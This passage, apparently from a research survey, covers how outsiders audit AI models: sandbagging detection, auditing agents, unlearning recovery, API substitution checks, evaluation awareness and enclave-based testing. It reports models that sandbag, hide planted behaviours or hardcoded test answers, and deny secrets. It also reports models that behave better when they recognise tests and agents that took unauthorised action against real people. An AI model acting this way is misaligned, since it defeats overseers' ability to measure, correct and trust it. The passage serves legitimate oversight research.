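Reading transcripts failed on Cedar because it made the same kinds of errors as a weaker model. Prompting was no better, since the same prompts often raised the scores of sound models as much as those of sandbaggers. The probes indicated deception in Cedar on many tasks, but double negatives also triggered them, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on the result.

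Fine-tuning helped most. After the team trained Cedar on a single correct solution to a task, its score on that task jumped, and the team's confidence that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. More time would probably have exposed Oak too. The team did not get to fine-tuning it on a hacking challenge during the game, and when the researchers did so afterward, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points. But fine-tuning also raised the science test score of a model that was not sandbagging by 10 points, which kept the team suspicious of it.

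The rules favoured white-box methods because they let the red team train its models to defeat black-box detection but not detectors that read activations. A dishonest developer could do both. The authors say they can't estimate detection rates from a single blue team and ten models, including those in an easier trial game.

### Prefilled answers against interpretability tools

Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They tested it on 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours and additional training not to confess to it. One model favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could write 25,000 tokens per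 investigation and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if at least one guess was right.

| The agent's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus the model writing the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus prefilling (the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer) | 51.6% |
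| Chat, plus honesty steering (changing activations to make the model more honest) | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, and each used a second AI model to write many varied prompts. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than chat. Much of the gain therefore came from a wider search, which an outsider can do with more queries.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit. These models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. On models with the stronger kind, the tools lowered the success rate by almost four percentage points. Honesty steering hurt results partly because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these.

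Despite the low scores, the activations held useful information in at least one case. A model secretly wrote the expected test answers into its code instead of solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder found features about competitive programming, but the agent responded by asking generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of such evidence. But as of November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* still reported no clear gains for auditing agents from activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

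Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also found that prefilling beat white-box tools. They trained models to use a secret (a particular word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender) while denying that they knew it. They then told a small AI auditor what kind of secret to look for and showed it one exchange and the output of one tool.

When the auditor asked for the secret directly, prefilling the answer with words like "My secret is" succeeded more than 90% of the time for the instruction and the gender. It mostly failed for the secret word, which training had strongly suppressed, but worked better when the auditor asked for the word in another language. White-box tools usually beat having no tool, but by a smaller margin. The authors suggest that a model can refuse to answer without retrieving the secret, so the activations may not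 contain it at that moment.

The model's reasoning text can also reveal a flaw. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted medical biases, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, in 163 versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. They trained only the final answers, not the reasoning. An AI auditor saw ten biased answers and then had 15 turns to identify the bias. The auditor tended to do better when a model's reasoning more often mentioned the patient's race, sex or age as a reason for the answer (correlation 0.79). The three white-box tools all helped the auditor find racial bias, but honesty steering made it worse at finding age bias.

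An outsider whose API shows only the model's answers would lack the evidence that best predicted success here. A developer could provide that evidence without exposing any activations.

### Tests that modify the model

Auditors can also modify a model to test its capabilities. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied unlearning, training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B and saved eight versions from each. Adding a model released by other researchers gave them 65 models trained to forget hazardous biology. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the activations or weights.

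One of the best unlearning methods lowered the model's score on a multiple-choice biology test from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, so a tester with API access might have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best attack that modified the model raised the score to 66%.

The stronger of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a private prompt attack that the rest of the team hadn't seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60. Fine-tuning used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. Some of the examples came from biology papers, so a model could have learned a little from them, but not enough to explain gains of this size.

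Fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what future prompt attacks might extract. Che and colleagues compare this to designing a building for several times its expected load. Prompts did better than fine-tuning on a few models, so the estimate isn't a strict upper limit. It may also be far too pessimistic about a model that users can reach only through prompts. All the models tested were derived from the same original model. *TamperBench* (2026) has since collected many such attacks and defences in one toolkit, making it easier to repeat these tests on other models.

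### What auditors know and what they can read

Lamerton and Roger varied the auditor's knowledge rather than access to the model. They planted a hidden loyalty to a particular politician in models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The models behaved normally except in rare circumstances, when they encouraged users to take extreme actions that would benefit the politician.

Auditors with black-box access tried five techniques, with 30 answers per technique for each model and level of knowledge. They never detected the loyalty when they knew only that the model might have one. Knowing the circumstances that triggered it didn't help. When they knew which politician to ask about, the best technique revealed the loyalty in 17% of answers, but most still revealed it rarely or never. By the rule of three, a technique that fails 30 times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to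 about 10%, so the zeros don't prove that the techniques were useless.

Access to the training data helped much more. The researchers mixed the planted examples into ordinary conversations and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 randomly chosen conversations looked. When an eighth of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted ones. When about 3% was planted, one of the top three was. These numbers are small, but one suspicious example can be enough to start an investigation, and it could also tell the auditor which politician to ask about. A more careful attacker might use data that looks harmless, which research cited in the paper suggests is possible. The researchers didn't test any white-box methods, so the study doesn't show whether activations would have revealed the loyalty.

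A comparison model may be just as important. When auditors knew both the politician and the trigger, an automated audit found loyal behaviour in 40% of conversations with the smallest trained model. But 70% of conversations with the original model, which had no planted loyalty, contained answers that looked loyal. An auditor without the original might have mistaken the model's ordinary behaviour for a planted loyalty. A developer can reduce this risk by giving auditors API access to earlier checkpoints.

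### Extras that don't require releasing the weights

None of the extra forms of access that helped auditors in these experiments requires a developer to hand over the weights, although several require more than a public API.

| Extra | Evidence that it helps | A way to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, user turns and raw text | Success rose from 35.5% to between 51.6% and 58.0% with a helper model (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Options in an evaluator's API |
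| Full reasoning text | Success was higher when the reasoning mentioned the bias (Wang and colleagues) | An API that doesn't hide or summarise it |
| Fine-tuning | Exposed Cedar (Taylor and colleagues); matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of 65 models (Che and colleagues) | A fine-tuning API or remote execution |
| Activations | Mixed: useful for some flaws, harmful for others (Sheshadri and colleagues) | Remote execution |
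| Training data | Revealed planted examples (Lamerton and Roger) | A search tool or on-site reading |
| More time | Would probably have exposed Oak (Taylor and colleagues) | A longer assessment |

Prefilling is black-box because the auditor supplies and reads text, but an ordinary chat interface may not allow it. Developers have reason to be careful with it, since people also use it to get around a model's refusals. They can limit prefilling to approved evaluators. They can do the same with fine-tuning and keep the modified model on their own servers.

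### From planted flaws to natural ones

Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find with white-box tools, because a short round of fine-tuning on a narrow topic can leave clear traces in a model's activations. In an earlier version of their experiment, Cywiński and colleagues found that white-box tools were unrealistically good at finding the secret word, so they added ten times as much unrelated chat to the training data in the final version. A flaw that arises gradually over a long training run might leave no such obvious trace.

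Careless planting can also damage a model and make its flaw harder to detect. Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 models from an earlier project with the logit lens, a tool that shows which words a model favours partway through its computation. The tool worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. But among their own models with a planted gender bias, a similar tool revealed less about those that had kept more of their ability to chat. How hard a planted flaw is to find therefore depends partly on how researchers planted it, and nobody knows which method best imitates a natural flaw. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether the gains from interpretability tools carry over to naturally arising behaviours.

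Taylor and colleagues suggest that their sandbaggers may have been harder to catch than real ones. The red team trained them to underperform by reflex, whereas a real sandbagger might have to work out when and how to underperform, and a monitor could read that reasoning. But fine-tuning might work less well on a real sandbagger, because the model could recognise training and perform well only during it.

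The auditors also knew they were in a game. All 56 models in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the agent never had to decide whether a model had one. The sandbagging game included some models that were not sandbagging, and the blue team at first accused all of these of sandbagging.

False alarms become a bigger problem when flaws are rare. Suppose a method flags 90% of flawed models and 10% of sound ones. In a game where two models in five are flawed, about 86% of the flagged models are flawed. If only one model in 100 is flawed, the figure falls to about 8%. An outsider using such a method on a real model would need further evidence before concluding that an alarm refutes the safety case.

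Success rates from these games also give a rough idea of how much a clean audit should lower the estimated chance of a hidden flaw. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw like those in AuditBench. If the agent investigates by chat alone and finds nothing, the chance falls only to 6.7%, because the agent misses such flaws almost two times in three. With the best black-box tool, it falls to 4.5%. On the hardest group of models, where success averaged 22.2% across tools, it would still be 8%. These calculations overstate the reduction, because they assume that the agent would recognise the correct answer among its ten guesses.

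## Testing a released model through its API

Outsiders can test a released model against the developer's published claims, but they have no planted flaw to look for. With an API key, they can rerun a benchmark (a fixed set of scored tasks), try to bypass the safeguards, check whether the API serves the model it names, and look for signs that the model behaves better when it is being tested.

### Rerunning a developer's benchmarks

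If an outsider gets a higher score on a dangerous task than the developer got from the same model, the developer's result no longer shows the limit of what the model can do. A lower score from an outsider proves much less, because the outsider may have set up the test badly.

METR and Anthropic got different scores for Claude Sonnet 3.6 on the same subset of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR got 0.51, and Anthropic later reported 0.21. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) points out that Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored only 0.24 in Anthropic's tests. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was therefore ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Stein-Perlman attributes the testers' different results to elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and surrounding software that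 testers use to draw out a model's abilities. This explanation is a guess, since Anthropic said only that the scores were not directly comparable.

The number of attempts can matter just as much. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it with several attempts per task and got about 0.72. A model that solves a task one time in ten has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. A single attempt is the fairer measure where one failure would expose an attacker, but many misusers can try again.

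Stein-Perlman also describes hacking tests on which Meta's model did poorly until other researchers improved the elicitation. On one set, the score rose from 5% to 100%. Meta's conclusion that the model lacked dangerous hacking abilities turned out to be true, but its tests gave no good reason to believe it.

Since June 2026, safeguards have been another reason for test scores to disagree. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 detects a restricted request, it passes the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis found that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions, and counted the weaker model's answers towards Fable's score. Another firm, Vals AI, published one score that included those answers and another that treated every refusal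 as a failure. Although either score may suit someone choosing a product, neither measures what Fable's own weights could do on the blocked questions, which is the subject of a claim about dangerous capabilities.

paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, tells how users came to believe in July that Fable 5 had become less capable. An outside benchmarking firm needed only a day to trace the apparent decline to the fallback. In September, Anthropic put a number on the effect for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share the same weights but have different safeguards. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, because its hacking safeguards interrupted tasks that had nothing to do with hacking.

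### Outside tests of misuse safeguards

A single attack that works repeatedly refutes a claim that a safeguard blocks some kind of harmful request, but a run of failed attacks is harder to interpret. The rule of three, which gives 3/n as an approximate 95% upper bound on the success rate after n failed attempts, doesn't apply because real attackers choose inputs to get past the safeguard and learn from each failure.

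Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. This is good evidence that the safeguards respond to plain requests and that they also block a lot of legitimate work, but it is little evidence of how they would hold up against a determined attacker. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic had both outside testers and its own staff try to get around the safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak, though less severe ones may exist. The strength of this evidence also depends on how skilled the testers were and how long they tried.

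Outsiders can write tests for a model as well as attack it, which leaves the developer less room to choose a flattering test. For example, the security company Gray Swan has a benchmark for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result yet seen on the benchmark.

Testers also have to decide which model they are attacking. paddo notes that every successful attack in Anthropic's own evaluations of the 5.1 models ran on the fallback model. A safety case that covered only Fable's own answers would leave out these failures, even though Fable users could encounter them.

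Test results for safeguards go out of date quickly because a developer can update the filters without changing the model's weights. Anthropic, for example, adjusted its filters between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 so that they would block fewer harmless requests. An outsider who found no jailbreak before such a change would need to repeat the tests on the new filters.

### Checking which model the API serves

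An outside result bears on a safety case only if the API serves the system that the case describes. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are one underlying model with different safeguards, so an outsider could confirm that an API runs the right weights and still be testing the wrong product.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check an API using only the text it returns. The tester compares its answers with answers from a reference, such as a copy of the published weights. If both come from the same model, answers from the two sources should resemble each other as much as answers from one source do. A tiny example shows the steps:

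1. Send the same prompt to both several times, with the same settings. Suppose the reference answers "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", while the API answers "a dog sat" and "a dog ran".
2. For each pair of answers, count the positions where the words match. The two reference answers match in two positions, and so do the two API answers. The four pairs that mix the sources match in 1, 0, 0 and 1 positions, an average of 0.5.
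3. Add the averages within each source and subtract twice the average between sources: 2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. The result estimates a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy. If the same model wrote everything, it should be close to zero.
4. Find out how often chance would produce so large a number. Shuffle the four answers into two new pairs and repeat the calculation. The two other possible groupings score 0 and −3, so the real one ranks first of three. Luck alone would do that a third of the time, which proves nothing. With four answers from each source there would be 35 groupings, and ranking first would have a probability of about 3%.

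The real test compares tokens or characters instead of words. Gao and colleagues simulated it with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4% across several kinds of alteration, including quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save money. The test also had more than a 50% chance of detecting fine-tuning after just 42 training steps, even when the tester used Wikipedia passages and the fine-tuning data was code.

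"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven produced text detectably different from the output of Meta's published weights, and each audit cost less than a dollar. One provider's Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. The test can't show why an endpoint differs, such as whether the provider swapped the model or only changed how it runs.

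Without published weights as a reference, outsiders can check whether a closed model has changed by comparing its answers with earlier ones from the same API. An evaluator who had access before release could save a set of answers and later compare them with the public version's. A new system prompt or filter could also change the answers, and a match would show only that the public model resembles the one the evaluator received.

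### Substitutes that are hard to detect

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied providers that try to avoid detection. A provider could send only some requests to a cheaper model. In their experiment, Gao's test did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from a quantised version. A provider could also recognise prompts from well-known benchmarks and use the real model for those.

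Other simple checks did poorly. Classifiers trained to tell a quantised model's text from the original's were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model its name fails if it has a hidden instruction to give a different one. Log-probabilities are much more sensitive to changes in the weights, but they vary slightly with the hardware, the provider can stop supplying them, and the tester needs a reference copy of the model. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method available to users reliably detects substitution by a determined provider, and consider secure enclaves the most robust alternative.

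Partial substitution has since become easier to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write. A substitute model adds such answers, whereas honest providers' different settings and system prompts shift all their answers together. The method runs the claimed model over each answer to calculate how improbable it is, finds the temperature (the setting for how random a model's choices are) that best fits the whole batch, and counts the answers that are still unusually improbable.

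With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents, API-TAIL had at least a 69% chance of detecting a 10% substitution in 13 of 16 experimental settings. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. Gao's test, adapted to allow for the same range of honest settings, detected none of the 10% substitutions it was tried on. In the three settings where API-TAIL did worse, the substitute was the previous release of the same model, and in one of them API-TAIL almost never detected it. This weakness matters when checking a safety case, because an out-of-date version is a likely mistake. The method also needs the claimed model's weights, so for a closed model an outsider would have to run it on the developer's machines.

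Resellers can also mislead outside researchers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", which claim to resell access to leading models, often in countries where the developers don't offer it. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. Of 24 endpoints they tested from three services, 11 failed a test of the model's identity and three more differed substantially from the official version. The accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash on medical exam questions fell from 83.82% through Google's API to about 37% through the resellers. Scores for harmful answers were sometimes lower than the official model's and sometimes nearly twice as high. A researcher using one of these services could therefore report a safety failure in a model they never tested, even if the endpoint had passed an identity test, because the service may switch models later.

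An official API's behaviour can also vary from one query to the next. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a 2026 commentary, criticises Anthropic for disclosing one safeguard deep in a system card. The safeguard activated on only 0.03% of queries, but the commentary warns that users would suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looked odd. An outsider sampling ordinary queries would need about 10,000 for a 95% chance of activating the safeguard at least once, and might not notice that the answer was weaker.

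### How evaluators measure evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a test can also change its behaviour, even if its weights and filters stay the same. Evaluators used to look for signs of this recognition mainly in the model's chain of thought. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview from June 2026, reports that Meta's Muse Spark mentioned being tested more often than any other model Apollo Research had evaluated. It named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and called the scenarios "classic alignment honeypots", meaning situations set up to tempt a model into misbehaving.

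For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic also checked the activations for signs that the model recognized it was being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the results, lists signs in both the text and the activations for 0.3% of turns, only in the text for 0.8%, and only in the activations for 6.5%. Another 9.4% of turns were unclear. Someone reading only the text would have found about one in seven of the turns with signs.

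Anthropic's more recent figures come from an AI investigator that uses interpretability tools to review whole transcripts. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the model's recognition of a test appears to have influenced a particular choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the results for recent models and complains that the results don't show how the choices changed.

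Evaluators can measure that change by altering what they tell a model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, then added one line saying the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes a more direct experiment with OpenAI's o3, in which researchers edited the model's reasoning to remove thoughts about being tested.

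| What evaluators measured | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of a test in the reasoning or output | Full text, including raw reasoning | Mythos Preview: 1.1% of turns |
| Recognition in the activations | Activations | Mythos Preview: 6.8% of turns |
| Recognition that appeared to influence a choice | Activations | Opus 5: 32% of transcripts; Mythos 5.1: 35%; Opus 5.5: 36%; Mythos 5.2: 43% |
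| Cheating, before and after a line announcing a benchmark | Ordinary API | Fable 5.1: 57% to 53%; Fable 5.2: 34% to 7% |
| Covert actions, before and after removing thoughts about testing | Ability to edit the reasoning | o3: 13.2% to 24.2% |

The percentages for Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.2 are not comparable, because the first is a share of transcripts and the second is a share of turns. In about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that this happened most in scenarios about things like resisting shutdown, where a false pass would be most dangerous.

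What a model writes about being tested is also a poor guide to its behaviour. *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts* (2026) reports that, across 32,000 runs on six models, test-like cues in the prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than mentions of testing in the model's reasoning did. These correlations don't show what caused the changes.

Evaluators increasingly warn that a model may have behaved well because it recognised the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but said it couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they recognised the test. In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had recognised them so often that the company no longer trusted the results (quoted in Willison,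 2025).

### Apollo's argument for deeper access

Apollo Research argues that more capable models will get better at recognising tests and at hiding that they recognise them. It concludes that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and always affects the results. To counter this, Apollo wants evaluators to have access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. If a developer suppresses the internal signals of evaluation awareness when testing its model, Apollo says outside evaluators should be able to do the same. It thinks isolated test environments could provide all this access while protecting the developer's secrets.

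An experiment with o3 gives evidence that a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. The model took covert actions nearly twice as often when researchers removed thoughts about testing from its reasoning, and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such thoughts. An ordinary API doesn't allow this kind of editing. Training the awareness away also seems difficult. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a researcher from the same project says the team removed examples showing evaluation awareness from part of the training process, but the awareness still increased.

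The strongest reply is that a safety case depends on what a model does, whatever it suspects about being tested, and outsiders can measure that without seeing inside it. peralice found a large effect by adding one sentence to a prompt. Anthropic had full access to Mythos 5.2's internals, but according to cheema it reported little or nothing about the size or direction of the effect on behaviour. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned testing far more than earlier models did, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

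Better tests may also reduce the problem. Ivanov reports making a set of alignment tests, called LURE, indistinguishable from real usage data. If a model can't tell the two apart, its ability to recognise cruder tests no longer matters. There is a hint of this in peralice's results too. Fable 5.2 seemed almost perfectly honest on most of the deliberate traps but cheated on an ordinary programming benchmark that happened to have exploitable flaws. peralice calls the findings very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work.

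Comparing a model's behaviour with and without mention of a test is better for refuting a claim about that behaviour than for confirming one. If a model cheats five times as often when nobody mentions a benchmark, its good behaviour under test is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, and an outsider can show that with an API key. But announcing a test has no effect on a model that has already guessed, so the small change in Fable 5.1 could mean that testing doesn't affect its behaviour or that it suspected a test from the start. Outsiders also can't easily build tests that look like real use, because the developer holds the records of real use.

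Apollo is therefore right that black-box tests aren't enough, though its evidence supports some of its requests better than others. The o3 experiment needed raw reasoning that researchers could edit, which a developer can provide without exposing activations. The case for access to activations rests on findings like those for Mythos Preview, where most of the time that the model recognized a test, its text didn't show it. Such findings show that a model may have noticed a test, but someone still has to find out whether it acted on that knowledge.

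### Raw reasoning, fewer safeguards and more time

A model that fails a hacking task may have lacked the skill, refused to help or failed on purpose, and its final answer could look the same in each case. Charnock and colleagues note that the chain of thought can help an evaluator tell a refusal or deliberate underperformance from a lack of skill. A summary of the chain of thought may leave out an important sentence, such as a passing remark that the task looks artificial. An evaluator with the raw text can search for such remarks and check a developer's count of them.

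Training can make even raw reasoning less informative. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) discusses an error that exposed about 8% of Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward function. The same error affected two earlier models before anyone noticed it. If training rewards reasoning for how it looks, a model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. An outsider who finds nothing incriminating in a model's reasoning can't determine through the API whether training put any pressure on that reasoning.

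Switching off safeguards lets an evaluator test the model's abilities directly. Anthropic gives some outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. In one of its own tests, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range linked to Anthropic's second tier of manipulation risk when running a simulated influence campaign. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. An evaluator with only the public version might have recorded a refusal and learned nothing about the ability. Evaluators still need the public version to test whether the safeguards work.

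These tests can themselves be dangerous. AISI runs some of its hacking tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems during such a test on 28 July 2026. The team found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The permissive conditions brought out behaviour that a more restricted test might have missed, but that behaviour also affected people outside the test. Evaluators who ask for a model with fewer safeguards therefore need to secure their own systems more tightly.

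The methods evaluators can use depend on how much time they have. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) divides testing into three tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. AISI has little confidence that these tests reveal a model's full abilities. Tests with manual elicitation and some expert red teaming take one to two weeks. Full red teaming and studies of whether a model helps people do dangerous tasks can take several weeks.

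Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On AISI's own scale, that was enough time for the automated tests but not for the checks that normally follow them. With longer access, evaluators can fix broken tasks and rerun surprising results, which reduces both false alarms and missed dangers. Charnock and colleagues also recommend that evaluators keep access to the same version after a newer one replaces it. Otherwise, nobody outside the company could repeat a disputed test on the model that produced the result.

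## Attested evaluations inside secure enclaves

An evaluator who tests a closed model through an API has to send the developer every question in plain text and trust that the answers come from the model named in the safety case. Evaluators have good reason to keep their questions secret, since a model that has trained on a test, even by accident, will score too high on it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets particularly poorly.

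A secure enclave can address both problems. It runs the evaluator's private test on the developer's private model without either party seeing what the other supplied, and the attestation ties the result to the software that ran.

### How attestation works

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how two organisations can share an enclave:

1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
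2. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.
3. The software loads in layers, from the firmware through the operating system to the evaluation program. Each layer takes a measurement of the next before handing over control. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the software changes.
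4. A participant sends the enclave a random number that it has never used before. The chip signs a report containing this number, all the measurements and a new public key that belongs to the enclave. The random number shows that the report is fresh. Without it, a dishonest host could change the software and then replay an old report.
5. The participant checks the signature and the random number, then compares the measurements with the values it expects. If they all match, it encrypts its data with the enclave's public key and sends it. Only the enclave described in the report can decrypt the data.

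Participants can know which values to expect because the software's builds are reproducible. The source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, so anyone can rebuild the software and calculate the hashes. If the operator swaps in different software, one honest person who rebuilds it and publishes the mismatch is enough to expose the swap. The lowest layers, such as the processor's microcode, are closed source, so participants have to trust Intel or AMD. But every customer gets the same versions of those layers, so an operator can't use them to target a particular victim.

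Matching measurements don't help if the software is insecure. If the operating system allows remote logins, for example, an administrator could log in after the chip has signed the report and change the evaluation code. Participants therefore have to read the code as well as check its hash. The code that runs a closed model may contain trade secrets, so Trask and colleagues let each side redact parts of its code, provided that the redacted parts call only approved functions, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave, so the redacted code can't either.

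### The double-blind test of Gemini

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares evaluating a model to giving an exam, where a perfect score means little if the student has seen the questions.

Two organisations separately tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a lightweight Google model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used prompts from a reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. No model had ever processed these prompts, which covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's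 context. The parties used PySyft, software supplied by the nonprofit OpenMined, to submit code and approve each other's submissions.

AVERI's test ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Intel's enclave technology, TDX, protected the processor side, and the GPU ran in its own confidential mode. The organisation that launches such an enclave can switch it off but has no other privileges, and code runs only after both parties approve it.

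According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the model's responses. AVERI's staff decrypted the responses and judged them. However, a developer who can't see the responses can't check the scoring or fix the particular failures the evaluator found.

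*Double Blind Evals* gives no scores and no number of prompts. The test is therefore evidence that two organisations can run such an evaluation on assets they really want to protect, and doesn't support any claim about Gemini's safety. Trask and colleagues, who include staff from all the participating organisations, also make three concessions:

- Some of Google's proprietary code stayed hidden without going through the approved list, because rewriting it to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering. Google told AVERI, which accepted the arrangement.
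- Nobody outside Google can reproduce the individual builds of the enclave's operating system, because they take private signing keys as inputs. Its source code is open, and outsiders have validated the process that builds it.
- Google's own services sign and verify the attestation report.

All three weaken the evaluator's guarantees but not Google's. An enclave is supposed to be safe unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude. Here, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the report, so a dishonest Google might have needed less help to compromise the enclave than the design intends. If AVERI mainly worried that prompts would accidentally leak into training data, the arrangement still protected them much better than an API would, but it would give weaker assurance against a developer that was trying to cheat.

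### Earlier trials, cost and scale

In 2024, OpenMined ran a smaller trial with Anthropic and AISI, described by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*. The trial used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's models and five rows of a biology dataset in place of AISI's confidential tests. Both were public, so a leak would have harmed nobody. Agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data and computing the result took only 71 seconds of that. Two years later, Trask and colleagues still name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

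In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) measured the overhead of using an enclave without a GPU by testing a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on three public benchmarks.

| | 2024 pilot | *Attestable Audits* (2025) | Gemini test by AVERI (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B, at 4 bits per weight | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Test material | Five rows of biology data | 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks | Unused AILuminate prompts |
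| Hardware | AMD processor and Nvidia H100, on Microsoft's cloud | Amazon enclave, no GPU | Intel processor and Nvidia H100, on Google's cloud |
| Secret assets | None | None | Weights and prompts |

In the Amazon enclave, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, about 2.2 times the $2.61 they cost on a similar processor without an enclave and 48 times the $0.12 they cost on an ordinary GPU. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens per second, so 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours, compared with roughly eight minutes on the GPU.

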